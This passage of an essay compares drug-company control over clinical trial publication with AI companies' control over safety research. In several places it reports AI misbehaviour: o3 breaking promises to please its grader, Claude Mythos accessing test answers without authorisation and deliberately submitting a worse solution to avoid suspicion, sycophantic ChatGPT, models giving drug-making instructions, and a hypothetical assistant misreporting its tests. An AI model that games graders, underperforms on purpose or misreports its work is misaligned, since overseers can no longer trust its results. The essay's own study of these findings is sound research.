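The schools were also much less strict about powers that let a sponsor control a paper without a veto. Half of them would let the sponsor write the first draft and limit the academics to suggesting changes. About a quarter would let the sponsor insert its own statistical analyses, and 41 percent would let it stop investigators from sharing data with outsiders after the trial had ended. In a trial with 50 hospitals, each investigator may see only her own patients' data, and without the full data she can't write a competing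 paper, even if her contract allows her to publish. An earlier survey of US medical schools, described by Duke Health, found that at the median school only 1 percent of agreements required that authors have independent access to all the data when reporting on a multi-hospital trial.

The American company Immune Response used its control of the data in this way in 2000. It had paid for a trial of its AIDS vaccine, Remune, and the results were negative. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) refused to let the company insert its own analysis into the paper. The company demanded that they not publish, withheld some of the data, and filed a $7 million legal action after the paper came out. It ended the dispute only after the university filed a counterclaim arguing that the contract allowed the researchers to publish.

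Counts of contract terms don't measure how often companies did anything like this. Kasenda and colleagues didn't ask investigators whether a sponsor had ever used its rights, but their tables allow a rough check. Researchers had published 61 percent of the trials in which the company could reject or review papers, and 72 percent of the trials without such limits. Only 39 trials had no limits, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Publication rates also don't measure how a sponsor can influence which results a paper contains.

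### What happened to 74 antidepressant trials

The best measurement of this problem comes from *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008). Erick Turner, a psychiatrist, had been a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug. He knew its files contained trials doctors had never read about.

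A company seeking approval for a drug must register with the FDA every trial it intends to rely on. The protocol must name the main outcome in advance, such as the change in a depression score after eight weeks. When the trial ends, the company must report the result for that outcome, and it gives FDA statisticians the raw data so they can rerun the analysis. A company can't quietly drop a failed trial from its FDA file, or pick a better-looking outcome after seeing the results.

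Turner and colleagues collected the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants it approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. Reviews of the four newer drugs were on the agency's website, and the team borrowed paper copies for the eight older drugs from colleagues who had obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act. The team then searched for a journal article on each trial. If they found none, they asked the company, and their last request was a certified letter with a deadline.

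| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, and 48 of them (94 percent) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, only 38 of 74 trials (51 percent) were positive.

The 11 trials in the fourth column are more troubling than the missing ones because readers had no reason to suspect a gap. In each trial, the drug failed on the main outcome the company had promised to measure, and the article presented some other, positive result as if it had been the main one. Nine of the articles left out the failed outcome, and two gave it less prominence. In the coding example, a company would plan to measure how often the assistant misreports its tests, find a rate of 6 percent,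 and instead publish a paper about how quickly the assistant works.

Turner and colleagues also measured how much better the drugs looked as a result. They used effect size, which is the difference between the average patient on the drug and the average patient on placebo, divided by how much patients vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The overall effect was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the complete FDA data, so the published effect was about a third too large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated patient does better than about 62 percent of those on placebo at an effect of 0.31, and about 66 percent at 0.41.

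Their figures also allow a rough split between the two ways of misleading readers. If every published trial had reported what the FDA recorded, the effect would have been 0.37, so about 0.06 of the 0.10 gap came from trials that were never published and about 0.04 from how the rest were written up. All 12 drugs looked better in the journals than in the FDA's files, by 11 to 69 percent.

Each drug still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials, so these results don't mean that antidepressants don't work. They couldn't tell who was responsible for the gaps, since companies may not have submitted the papers or journals may have rejected them. Journals prefer positive results, but that doesn't easily explain why 11 articles changed their main outcome. The team excluded articles that covered several trials, so it probably counted some trials published only in those articles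 as unpublished.

Some companies replied that they put trial results on their own websites or in online registries, according to Medical News Today. A determined researcher might have found those results, but most doctors read journals and probably would not have seen them.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined whether reporting had improved by applying the same method to 30 trials, with 13,747 patients, of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Half of the trials were positive, as before, and all 15 of those were published in journals. Of the other 15, seven (47 percent) were published with their disappointing results stated openly, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs by the team's updated count. Six were never published, and companies published two only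 as a combined analysis that made them look positive.

The effect size was 0.29 in journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, so the inflation had halved. When the team counted only the doses that the FDA clearly approved, the inflation disappeared. The remaining problem was concentrated in two drugs. Five of the six missing trials were of vilazodone, whose effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the complete data. The team found no selective reporting for the two newest drugs.

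By then the law required companies to register many trials and report results, and journals had begun to insist on registration. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part in the improvement, though they note that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of it anyway. With only four drugs, one careless or careful company can change the overall result.

### Do company-funded studies favour the company?

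Turner's method needs a regulator's file for every trial. Most researchers have had to use a cruder method, comparing company-funded studies with studies funded by others. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that had made this comparison for drugs and medical devices.

Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report results that favoured the sponsor's product (a risk ratio of 1.27). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. The risk ratio for favourable conclusions, meaning how the authors interpreted their results, was 1.34, which would give 67 in 100.

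The company studies' conclusions also matched their own results less often, with a ratio of 0.83. This suggests that part of the problem is in the writing, which readers can correct for by reading the tables instead of the conclusion. For harmful side effects, Lundh and colleagues found no clear difference. The ratio was 1.37, but the data were so thin that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.64 to 2.93.

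The review found little sign that poor trial quality explains why company studies favour the sponsor. Company studies were as good as others on most standard checks and better on one, as they were more likely to keep patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The sponsor's advantage must come from something those checks miss. Companies could be choosing a weak rival drug for comparison, picking among several outcomes, or deciding which trials to publish. The cause could also be innocent, since a sensible company tests drugs that it already has good reason to think will work.

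*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses the possibility that sponsored drugs look better because they are better. Companies often test the same two psychiatric drugs against each other, and the funder varies from trial to trial, so the paper compares trials of identical drugs. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own maker had paid. In an example given by ScienceBlog, Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that its maker, Wyeth, funded alone, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Three trials are too few to prove much, and the paper's finding rests on all the drugs it studied.

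Oostrom found that differences between company trials and others in length, dose, size or type of patient mattered little, while selective publication mattered much more. She suggests that registering trials in advance may overcome the problem, which fits what Turner and colleagues found for the newest antidepressants.

*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, a 2023 review by Nejstgaard, Laursen, Lundh and colleagues, combined studies that compared trials within the same meta-analysis, so that the trials in each comparison addressed a similar question. Overall, it found no statistically clear difference in estimated treatment effects between commercially funded trials and others. Trials in which the funder might have influenced the design, analysis or reporting exaggerated the treatment's benefit by about 12 percent, while studies that looked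 at commercial funding alone found no exaggeration.

This is only a comparison between subgroups, and Nejstgaard and colleagues called for the result to be confirmed, but it may explain why earlier studies disagree. A company that funds research without getting involved in it may do little harm. If so, a disclosure that names only the funder omits the more useful information, the funder's role in the research.

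Favourable results remain common in the trials that doctors rely on most. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials that companies funded alone (92 percent) and in 85 of 106 that they funded with others (80 percent). Some of this must reflect which trials become famous, because a drug that fails rarely attracts many citations.

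### Betty Dong and levothyroxine

Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at UCSF, learned how a company can stop a paper. In 1987 Flint Laboratories paid her to compare Synthroid, the thyroid hormone it made, with three cheaper versions, and it expected the results to favor Synthroid. Synthroid dominated the market, and the company maintained that patients couldn't safely switch to another brand.

By the end of 1990 Dong had results from 22 women showing that the four products were equivalent. Her contract barred her from publishing the data without the company's written consent. Boots, which by then owned Synthroid, spent the next few years attacking the study and complaining to the university, which investigated and found only minor problems.

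Dong submitted the paper to the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) anyway. The journal accepted it after review and scheduled it for January 1995. Boots threatened to sue, and the university's lawyers, who had first supported her, told her she would have to defend herself without its help. She withdrew the paper less than two weeks before publication. Boots staff then published their own analysis of her data, which reached the opposite conclusion.

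The *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in April 1996. The FDA then criticised the company's claims for Synthroid, and Knoll, which had bought the product, dropped its objection. JAMA published the study in April 1997, more than six years after Dong finished it. Her team estimated that switching patients to the cheaper versions could save Americans $356 million a year. Specialists have continued to debate how well this kind of test separates thyroid products, so at least some of Boots' scientific objections had merit, but the company could have raised them in a letter to the journal.

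### Nancy Olivieri and deferiprone

Unlike Dong's sponsor, which delayed news about price, Nancy Olivieri's tried to delay a warning to patients. Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, was testing deferiprone in children and young adults with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease that requires regular transfusions. The transfusions load the body with iron, and deferiprone was a pill meant to remove it. The drug company Apotex helped pay for her trials.

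In 1996 she concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients. The hospital's ethics board told her to revise the consent forms and inform the participants. A contract she had signed in 1993 for one of the trials barred her from disclosing that trial's results without Apotex's consent until a year after it ended. The company disagreed with her reading of the data, ended the trials and warned her that it would take legal action if she told patients or anyone else about her findings.

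She told them anyway, and in early 1997 she found signs that the drug might also worsen liver scarring. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published her findings in August 1998, after the year had run out. In 2001, an inquiry for Canada's association of university teachers concluded that the hospital and the University of Toronto hadn't supported her effectively. The university had been discussing a large donation from Apotex during the dispute.

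The inquiry ruled on people's conduct but didn't resolve the dispute about the drug. Other researchers, some of them funded by Apotex, didn't find the liver damage she had reported. Regulators approved deferiprone in Europe in 1999 and in the United States in 2011, mainly for patients whom other treatments don't help enough. Doctors should be able to share a plausible warning before it is proved, but a contract that covers all trial information makes no exception for warnings.

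### Study 329

In the 1990s, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested its antidepressant paroxetine in Study 329, a trial of 275 teenagers with depression. Some got paroxetine, some an older drug and some a placebo. Paroxetine did no better than placebo on either of the protocol's two main outcomes, or on any of the secondary outcomes named in advance.

In 1998 company staff wrote in an internal document that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that paroxetine hadn't been shown to work, because this would harm the drug's image. The company held the data and paid a medical writing firm, whose writer produced the first draft of the paper. The *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* published it in 2001 with 22 authors, most of them academics. The paper concluded that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective for teenagers with major depression,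 relying on outcomes the researchers had added later. It described most of the suicidal behaviour in the paroxetine group as "emotional lability".

Turner and colleagues later found the same change of outcome in 11 articles on adults. The paper thanked the writer by name for editorial assistance but did not describe what she had done. The academic authors have defended their work and denied that anyone ghostwrote it.

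The truth came out through regulators and courts. In 2003, after seeing the company's data on young patients, the British drug regulator advised doctors not to use paroxetine for depression in under-18s. New York State sued GSK in 2004 for hiding negative results. GSK settled for $2.5 million without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to post summaries of its trials online. Documents from this and other lawsuits allowed outsiders to compare the paper with the protocol. In 2015 an independent team with access to the patient-level records published a full reanalysis in the *BMJ*. It found that the drug was no better than placebo and increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The journal that printed the 2001 paper rejected calls to retract it.

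### Vioxx and the ghostwriters

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. Its selling point was that it caused less stomach bleeding than older painkillers. Merck designed and paid for a trial of about 8,000 patients to test this, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. Two of the authors were Merck employees.

The trial showed the benefit for the stomach, but also that heart attacks were about four times as common on Vioxx as on naproxen, the comparison drug. The article suggested that naproxen might be protecting people's hearts. It also left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group, which would have raised that group's total from 17 to 20, against four on naproxen. All three were in patients at low risk, although the article said the extra heart attacks were confined to people at high risk.

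Merck said the three cases came after a cut-off date set in advance. But in December 2005 the journal's editors published a formal expression of concern, after learning from a document in a lawsuit that at least two authors had known about the cases months before publication. Merck had already withdrawn Vioxx in September 2004, because another of its trials had found that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims.

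The lawsuits also made public Merck's documents on how it produced articles. Joseph Ross and colleagues reported on about 250 of them in JAMA in 2008. For clinical trials, Merck employees often wrote the manuscript and then recruited an academic, who might appear as first author. One draft had "External author?" in place of a name. For review articles, which summarise other people's research, Merck often hired a firm to write the text and paid an academic to be named as its author. Of 72 review articles, only half disclosed Merck's sponsorship or any payment to the author.

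Merck replied that outside authors had made real contributions. The four researchers had done paid work for people suing the company, but they quoted the documents, so readers can judge the drafts for themselves.

People use "ghostwriting" both for leaving someone who did the work off the author list and for listing someone who did little, and the two often go together. In *Ghost authorship in industry-initiated randomised trials*, Gøtzsche's group looked for missing people in the same 44 Danish trials whose contracts they had studied. They counted anyone who wrote the protocol, did the statistics or wrote the manuscript but wasn't named anywhere in the article. They found such people in 33 trials, and in 31 of these the missing person was a statistician.

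That is less scandalous than a professor taking money to sign an article, and many of those statisticians probably did honest work. But the statistician decides which patients to count and which outcome is primary, and decisions of that kind produced the misleading antidepressant articles. Readers therefore need to know who employed the statistician to judge whether the sponsor could shape the result.

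### Why anyone could measure the bias

Turner and colleagues could count the missing antidepressant trials only because the FDA had a list of them that the companies couldn't edit. The agency learned about each trial before anyone knew the result, kept the original plan and got the raw data. The team could therefore compare the published outcome with the planned one. Without that list, they would have had 51 articles, nearly all of them positive, and no way to tell whether the drugs worked as well as the articles reported. Nobody outside the AI companies holds a similar list of their safety studies.

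Before 2008, researchers looked for reporting bias by surveying authors, who may not remember or admit what they left out, and by checking published results for suspicious patterns, such as too few small trials with poor outcomes. Turner and colleagues noted that none of the statistical tests for such patterns could reliably detect the bias or rule it out.

The FDA's file has gaps too. It covers the trials that a company submits to win approval, but not necessarily those it runs afterwards to promote a drug. It is also a better record of whether drugs work than of whether companies reported their harms fully. Agencies don't always act on the data they hold. In 2000, Merck sent the FDA its data on the three missing heart attacks, and in February 2001 the agency posted an analysis that included them. Doctors could have read it more than three years before Merck withdrew the drug, but the journal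 article went uncorrected.

Regulators' files don't record why a company left a trial unpublished. Researchers learned the reasons in the case of Study 329, and learned about Merck's writing firms, from internal documents that came out through legal action. By the time patients and states sued, doctors had been prescribing both drugs for years.

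## How far does company control shape the published record on AI safety?

Suppose AI companies complete 100 safety studies in a year, 40 of them with unfavourable results, and release all 60 favourable studies but only 10 of the unfavourable ones. Readers see 70 papers, of which 10 (14 percent) report unfavourable results, although the true share is 40 percent. They would see the same 70 papers if the companies had done only those 70 studies and released them all, so nobody can work out the rate of withholding from the published papers alone.

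The ratio of unfavourable to favourable results in print equals the ratio among all completed studies, multiplied by the release rate for unfavourable results divided by the release rate for favourable ones. In the example, 40/60 × 0.25/1 = 1/6, which matches the 10 unfavourable and 60 favourable papers. Readers see only the 1/6. To work out the underlying ratio, they need more information, such as a complete list of studies like the one US regulators had for antidepressants. Independent studies of the same question would also work, provided their authors publish whatever they find.

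A company can hold back a lot of research without biasing the published record. If it blocks half of its papers regardless of their results, the share of unfavorable findings among the published papers stays the same. Google DeepMind's embargo alone is therefore weak evidence of bias, but its reported blocking of papers that showed Gemini performing worse than a rival is much stronger evidence.

Selective publication can also mislead readers even when every published result is honest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* gives the example of a social media company that publishes a successful way of reducing hate speech. Outsiders can't know whether this was the company's first attempt or the first that seemed to work. If the company with the coding assistant tries 20 useless fixes for false test reports, and each trial has a 5 percent chance of showing an improvement that isn't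 real, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one fix will seem to work.

### Which topics companies write about

The topics of published papers are easier to count than unpublished results. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", then used an OpenAI model to identify which of the matching papers were about safety or reliability. The model sorted the remaining 1,178 papers into eight categories.

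Companies do publish on safety. Strauss and colleagues found that about 16 percent of company papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with 12 percent of university papers, after crediting each institution with its share of the authors. The companies concentrated on alignment, which means making models behave as people intend, and on testing models before release. Universities dominated work on ethics and bias.

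The team also searched for papers on eight areas where deployed AI could do serious harm. These made up 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. The gap is small, and it shrinks a little with the lower totals in the paper's appendix. But the differences between topics are larger. The shares below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
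|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Flattery, persuasion and similar behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Factual and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |

Relative to their output, companies wrote about factual and coding errors twice as often as universities did. Those errors reflect badly on the companies' own products, but customers want them fixed, and a company that reduces them has a better product to sell. Misinformation and medical use expose companies to lawsuits and regulation and offer less commercial reward.

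Neither group published anything on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families had already sued one chatbot company over harm to teenagers. Company control can't be the only reason, because OpenAI doesn't review professors' papers. But professors lack the usage logs that would make such a study easy. Strauss and colleagues also attribute the gap to many safety researchers' belief that the worst danger will come from future models acting on their own. Researchers who believe this will choose to study alignment rather than addiction without any pressure from a manager.

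The keyword search used medical terms like "hospital" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper on chatbots and self-harm that didn't use them. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, where companies report much of their testing. *Brainrot* (2026) searched documents including technical reports and system cards from leading US and Chinese developers between 2022 and 2025. It concluded that the field had overlooked addiction and deskilling, the loss of skills that people hand over to AI. So adding system cards doesn't seem to close the gap.

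Social media research shows a similar pattern. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that papers with industry ties were unusually common in work on why users share misinformation, and rare in work on how the platforms' structure spreads content. They say this is consistent with industry steering attention from products to consumers, but that they can't prove it.

Company papers are also cited far more often. In the Strauss sample they averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers, and OpenAI's averaged 278. Companies produced about 30 percent of the papers but received about 60 percent of the citations. After the team controlled for topic, company papers still had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1 percent. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also reports a citation advantage for papers funded by large technology companies.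 It found that industry-funded papers cite one another more than they cite other work, but only by about 2 percent. When companies ignore a topic, it therefore loses more attention than the paper counts suggest.

In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg counted the language-processing papers that companies had a chance to influence, meaning those with at least one company author. They identified company authors by searching affiliations for company names and abbreviations such as "Ltd". The share of papers with a company author stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 and had passed a third by 2024. Over the whole period it was 35 percent at EMNLP, a leading conference, and 18 percent at workshops, which get less attention.

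The study counted ties but didn't compare what the two groups found. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest using their data to check whether researchers publish differently after joining a company.

### When companies and outsiders measure the same thing

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers and outsiders report about seven subjects, including bias, privacy, energy use and the working conditions of people who label data. The researchers examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them independent. They scored the detail of each from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the test properly). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64.

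Much of that gap comes from how the comparison works. An academic paper on bias is in the sample because it is about bias, while a developer's release report has to cover everything and may include only a paragraph on bias. The scores also measure detail, not whether the result was good or bad. Profit can't explain all of the gap, because non-profit developers scored the same as companies on their release reports (0.56), and universities scored only slightly higher (0.77).

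The decline in reporting within companies is harder to excuse, because they had produced such figures before. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its latest one, and Google and Anthropic showed similar declines. Reporting on energy and emissions fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023.

Ten people who work for model developers gave the team some of the reasons for the omissions. One said bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. This is direct testimony of selective publication, but the speakers were anonymous and most of the omissions they described were of whole topics. Others blamed a lack of staff and good tests, which is a plausible explanation for the omissions on privacy and labour conditions.

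Few public benchmark scores can be checked against another organisation's result. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 results for 5,816 models in *Evaluation Cards*. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Among the 181 cases where several organisations had measured the same thing, 94 (52 percent) disagreed by more than the team's 5 percent threshold. The paper doesn't report whether developers' scores were higher, and different test settings could cause many of the disagreements.

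Developers were the only source for 0.8 percent of results on standard safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1 percent of results on tests of AI agents. Company choices can shape the published record more when tests are new and expensive, or need access to unreleased models.

Epoch AI, a research institute, ran GPQA Diamond, a popular test of very hard science questions, on the best available model from each of eight developers. Seven of the developers had published their own scores, of which six were higher than Epoch's and one was lower. The average difference was about one percentage point, which is well within chance. Epoch isn't completely independent of the developers, since OpenAI paid for its FrontierMath benchmark, but others can easily check its figures.

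*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that models look slightly better on the benchmarks that leading labs choose to report than on those the labs never mention. Some cases are flagrant, though. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites the admitted manipulation of results to exaggerate what Meta's Llama 4 could do.

The direction seems to reverse when a high score is bad news. Companies test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computers, and a strong result may oblige them to add safeguards or delay a release. The 2025 post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* collects cases in which these tests came out too low:

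- On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from its Sonnet 3.6 model, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model.
- Other researchers repeated Meta's hacking tests with a better setup, and on one set the success rate rose from 5 to 100 percent.
- Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts.

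The post describes these examples as cherry-picked. Anthropic had warned that its score wasn't directly comparable with METR's, Google DeepMind corrected its own figure, and Meta's model turned out not to be dangerous even after the retest. A company can underestimate its model's abilities without anyone hiding anything. Getting the best out of a model takes weeks of adjusting tools and instructions. Engineers preparing a product launch have a strong reason to do that work, but staff have less reason when success means more work for the company.

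### Bad news that companies publish

Companies have published some unfavourable findings, including in several well-known papers. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own internal safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed.

OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude models matched or slightly beat its own best model, o3, at following an operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. Claude did worse than o3 at resisting users who tried to persuade it to ignore its safeguards. In a test of factual accuracy, Claude refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while o3 and the smaller o4-mini refused less often and made up more answers. Anthropic's half of the joint tests was less favorable to OpenAI. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment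 tests* (2025), three OpenAI models were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

Publishing the results took some courage, but less than it might seem, because each company knew that a competitor also had them, which made them hard to suppress. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 a few weeks earlier and could say that it improved on several of the faults.

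*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, is a better example. They wanted to know whether a model does what its developers intend or what it thinks will earn a high score from its grader, the automated process that marks its answers during training. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

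To test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its developers', the team trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents said that the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finishing the task. Both copies then got a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. If a model follows only its developers' preferences, what it was taught about the grader shouldn't affect whether it breaks the promise.

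A version of o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as companies use more of this kind of training.

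OpenAI let its staff publish the finding that its training method can teach models to break promises. But the versions they tested had received no safety training and were not for sale, and o3 was an old model by then. Much of the unfavourable evidence that companies choose to publish has one of these features. Anthropic (2026) published the results of simulations designed to provoke bad behaviour in 14 models, six of them its own. Its system card for Claude Mythos describes the model getting unauthorised access to a test's answers and then submitting a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

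Companies more rarely publish how often their current products fail users. OpenAI came close after an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The company began withdrawing the update after three days and published an account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), within a week. Users had already complained about the update in public.

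Outsiders have had to do some of the safety research on AI products. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and says about 40 million people use it every day. *Independent study questions safety of ChatGPT Health* (ICT&health, 2026) reports that researchers at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York published a safety analysis the next month, which found potential risks in the product's advice on emergencies and suicide. The researchers could test the product because anyone can ask it questions, but measuring how often it gives real patients bad advice would require access to OpenAI's logs.

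### Why companies publish it

Many of the companies' scientists surely believe in openness, and some have left because of restrictions on publishing. But if that belief explained what the companies publish, they should report bad news about current products as readily as about experimental versions, and they don't seem to.

Recruitment fits the pattern better. Bosten and Kleinberg cite research showing that companies collaborate with universities partly to find future employees and win public trust. Talented researchers want to publish clever methods that their peers will admire. The reward-seeking paper introduced such a method and, along with it, a finding about o3. A count of how often the coding assistant misreports its test results is useful to customers but would bring researchers little recognition, so it might go unwritten even at a company with no publication review.

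Regulation explains less of the voluntary work. One developer told Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". That explains well why reporting on emissions could collapse so quickly, but not the 2025 cross-tests, which no law required. Both companies may have hoped, though, that voluntary testing would make strict laws seem less necessary.

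The wish to make models look powerful could explain why companies publish alarming findings about hacking ability, which is impressive as well as frightening. Critics often suggest this motive for alarming findings in general, but it is a poor explanation for findings that a model flatters people or cheats on tests, since no customer wants either. It would also lead companies to exaggerate dangerous abilities, whereas retests of Anthropic's, Meta's and Google DeepMind's models found that the companies had understated them. A company can still gain from a dramatic announcement while its routine tests understate the same ability, because different teams with different incentives produce the two.

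### Which way the record leans

Putting all this together gives a different answer for each kind of finding.

| Kind of finding | Likely bias in the public record | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that help sell a model | Slightly too high, if at all | Good for one benchmark, thin for others |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Too low | A few striking retests, chosen by a critic |
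| Misbehaviour in experiments | No clear direction | Many published examples, but no count of unpublished ones |
| Social costs, such as bias and energy use | Too little reported, and less than before | Good, and some developers admit the motive |
| Harm from products in use | Too little reported, so the record is too reassuring | Good on the gap, weak on the cause |

The conclusion about experiments could easily change. Companies publish many unflattering studies of misbehaving models, but readers can't tell from these what share of such studies the companies release, just as they couldn't from the 10 unfavourable papers in the opening example. The companies might have done 12 such studies or 40.

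Company control probably distorts the published record most on harm from products in use, because companies decide both what gets published and who sees the logs. People interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the neutrality of company research but valued the companies' access to data on how people really use AI. Independent researchers can't replace that data. If nobody writes up the coding assistant's 6 percent result, an outside team can run its own 300 tasks, but it can't find out how many customers have already shipped software relying on tests that never ran.

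## Which of medicine's rules worked, and would they work for AI safety research?

Medicine's most useful rule against sponsor control made companies announce a trial before anyone knew the result. Rules about the content of research contracts did less, largely because sponsors could take their money elsewhere. AI safety research also has funders with a stake in the results, confidential data and dependent researchers, but it lacks some of what made medicine's rules work, above all a regulator that can keep a product off the market.

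### Contract rules from editors and universities

By 2001 the editors of the leading medical journals had concluded that academics couldn't protect themselves from sponsors' bad terms. Commercial research firms were getting 60 percent of the drug industry's research grants in the United States, so a professor who refused those terms knew that the sponsor would find someone who accepted them.

In *Sponsorship, authorship and accountability* (2001), Davidoff, DeAngelis, Drazen and colleagues announced that their journals would not publish a study if the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. The 13 signatories included the editors of *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They would let a sponsor review a manuscript for a fixed period, such as 30 to 60 days, to protect patents. Authors would have to describe the sponsor's role, and many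 journals would ask the responsible author to sign a statement that he or she had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish.

Only the editors could enforce this, and the formal requirements they adopted were weaker than the announcement. Editors "may choose not to consider" an article if the sponsor had controlled the right to publish. The text encouraged them to look at contracts but did not require it. In practice, journals relied mostly on the author's signature.

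Duke Health's *Agreements for Industry-Sponsored Clinical Trials Often Fail to Protect Researchers’ Independence* (2002) describes a survey of 108 medical schools. At the median school, fewer than 1 percent of contracts guaranteed publication. The survey began two months after the statement, too soon for the editors' rule to have changed much, but Kevin Schulman, who led it, said institutions "feel almost powerless in these contracts", according to KFF Health News' *Researchers Say They Have Little Input in Studies Sponsored by Drug Companies*.

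Seventeen years after the statement, *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) examined 200 recent company-funded trials from leading journals. Company staff helped analyse the data in 146 of them, but academic authors did in only 79. Academics helped write up almost all of the trials, so many academics were vouching for analyses that other people had done.

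The pattern is similar among the 600 highly cited trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, more than a third of which appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 303 trials that companies funded alone, 113 were analyzed entirely by company analysts, and only one had data that outsiders could already get. But the full protocol was available for 92 percent of these 303 trials, compared with 72 percent of the others. Companies seem to have met demands for a document readers can check much more readily than demands to share control.

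Universities tried to set their own standards and ran into the competition the editors had described. Surveys found that a fairly large share of trial investigators would accept terms giving sponsors considerable control over results, so a strict contracts office could find its own professors arguing for the sponsor. Schulman thought medical schools would have to insist on the editors' terms as a group. Many American medical centres now offer sponsors a shared template, the Accelerated Clinical Trial Agreement, which leaves less to negotiate. Its effect on what gets published is unclear.

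### Registration

From 2005, the same committee of editors required researchers to register a trial in a public database in advance if they wanted to publish it in a member journal. The entry gives the trial's design and the main outcome it will measure, so anyone can later compare the plan with the article. In 2007 Congress required many trials of drugs and devices to be registered no later than 21 days after the first patient enrols, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.

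Journals enforced their rule unevenly. *Registration of published randomized trials*, which combined 19 earlier studies, estimated that the share of published trials with a registration rose from 25 percent in 2005 to 52 percent in 2015. That is a big increase, but nearly half of the trials published in 2015 were still unregistered.

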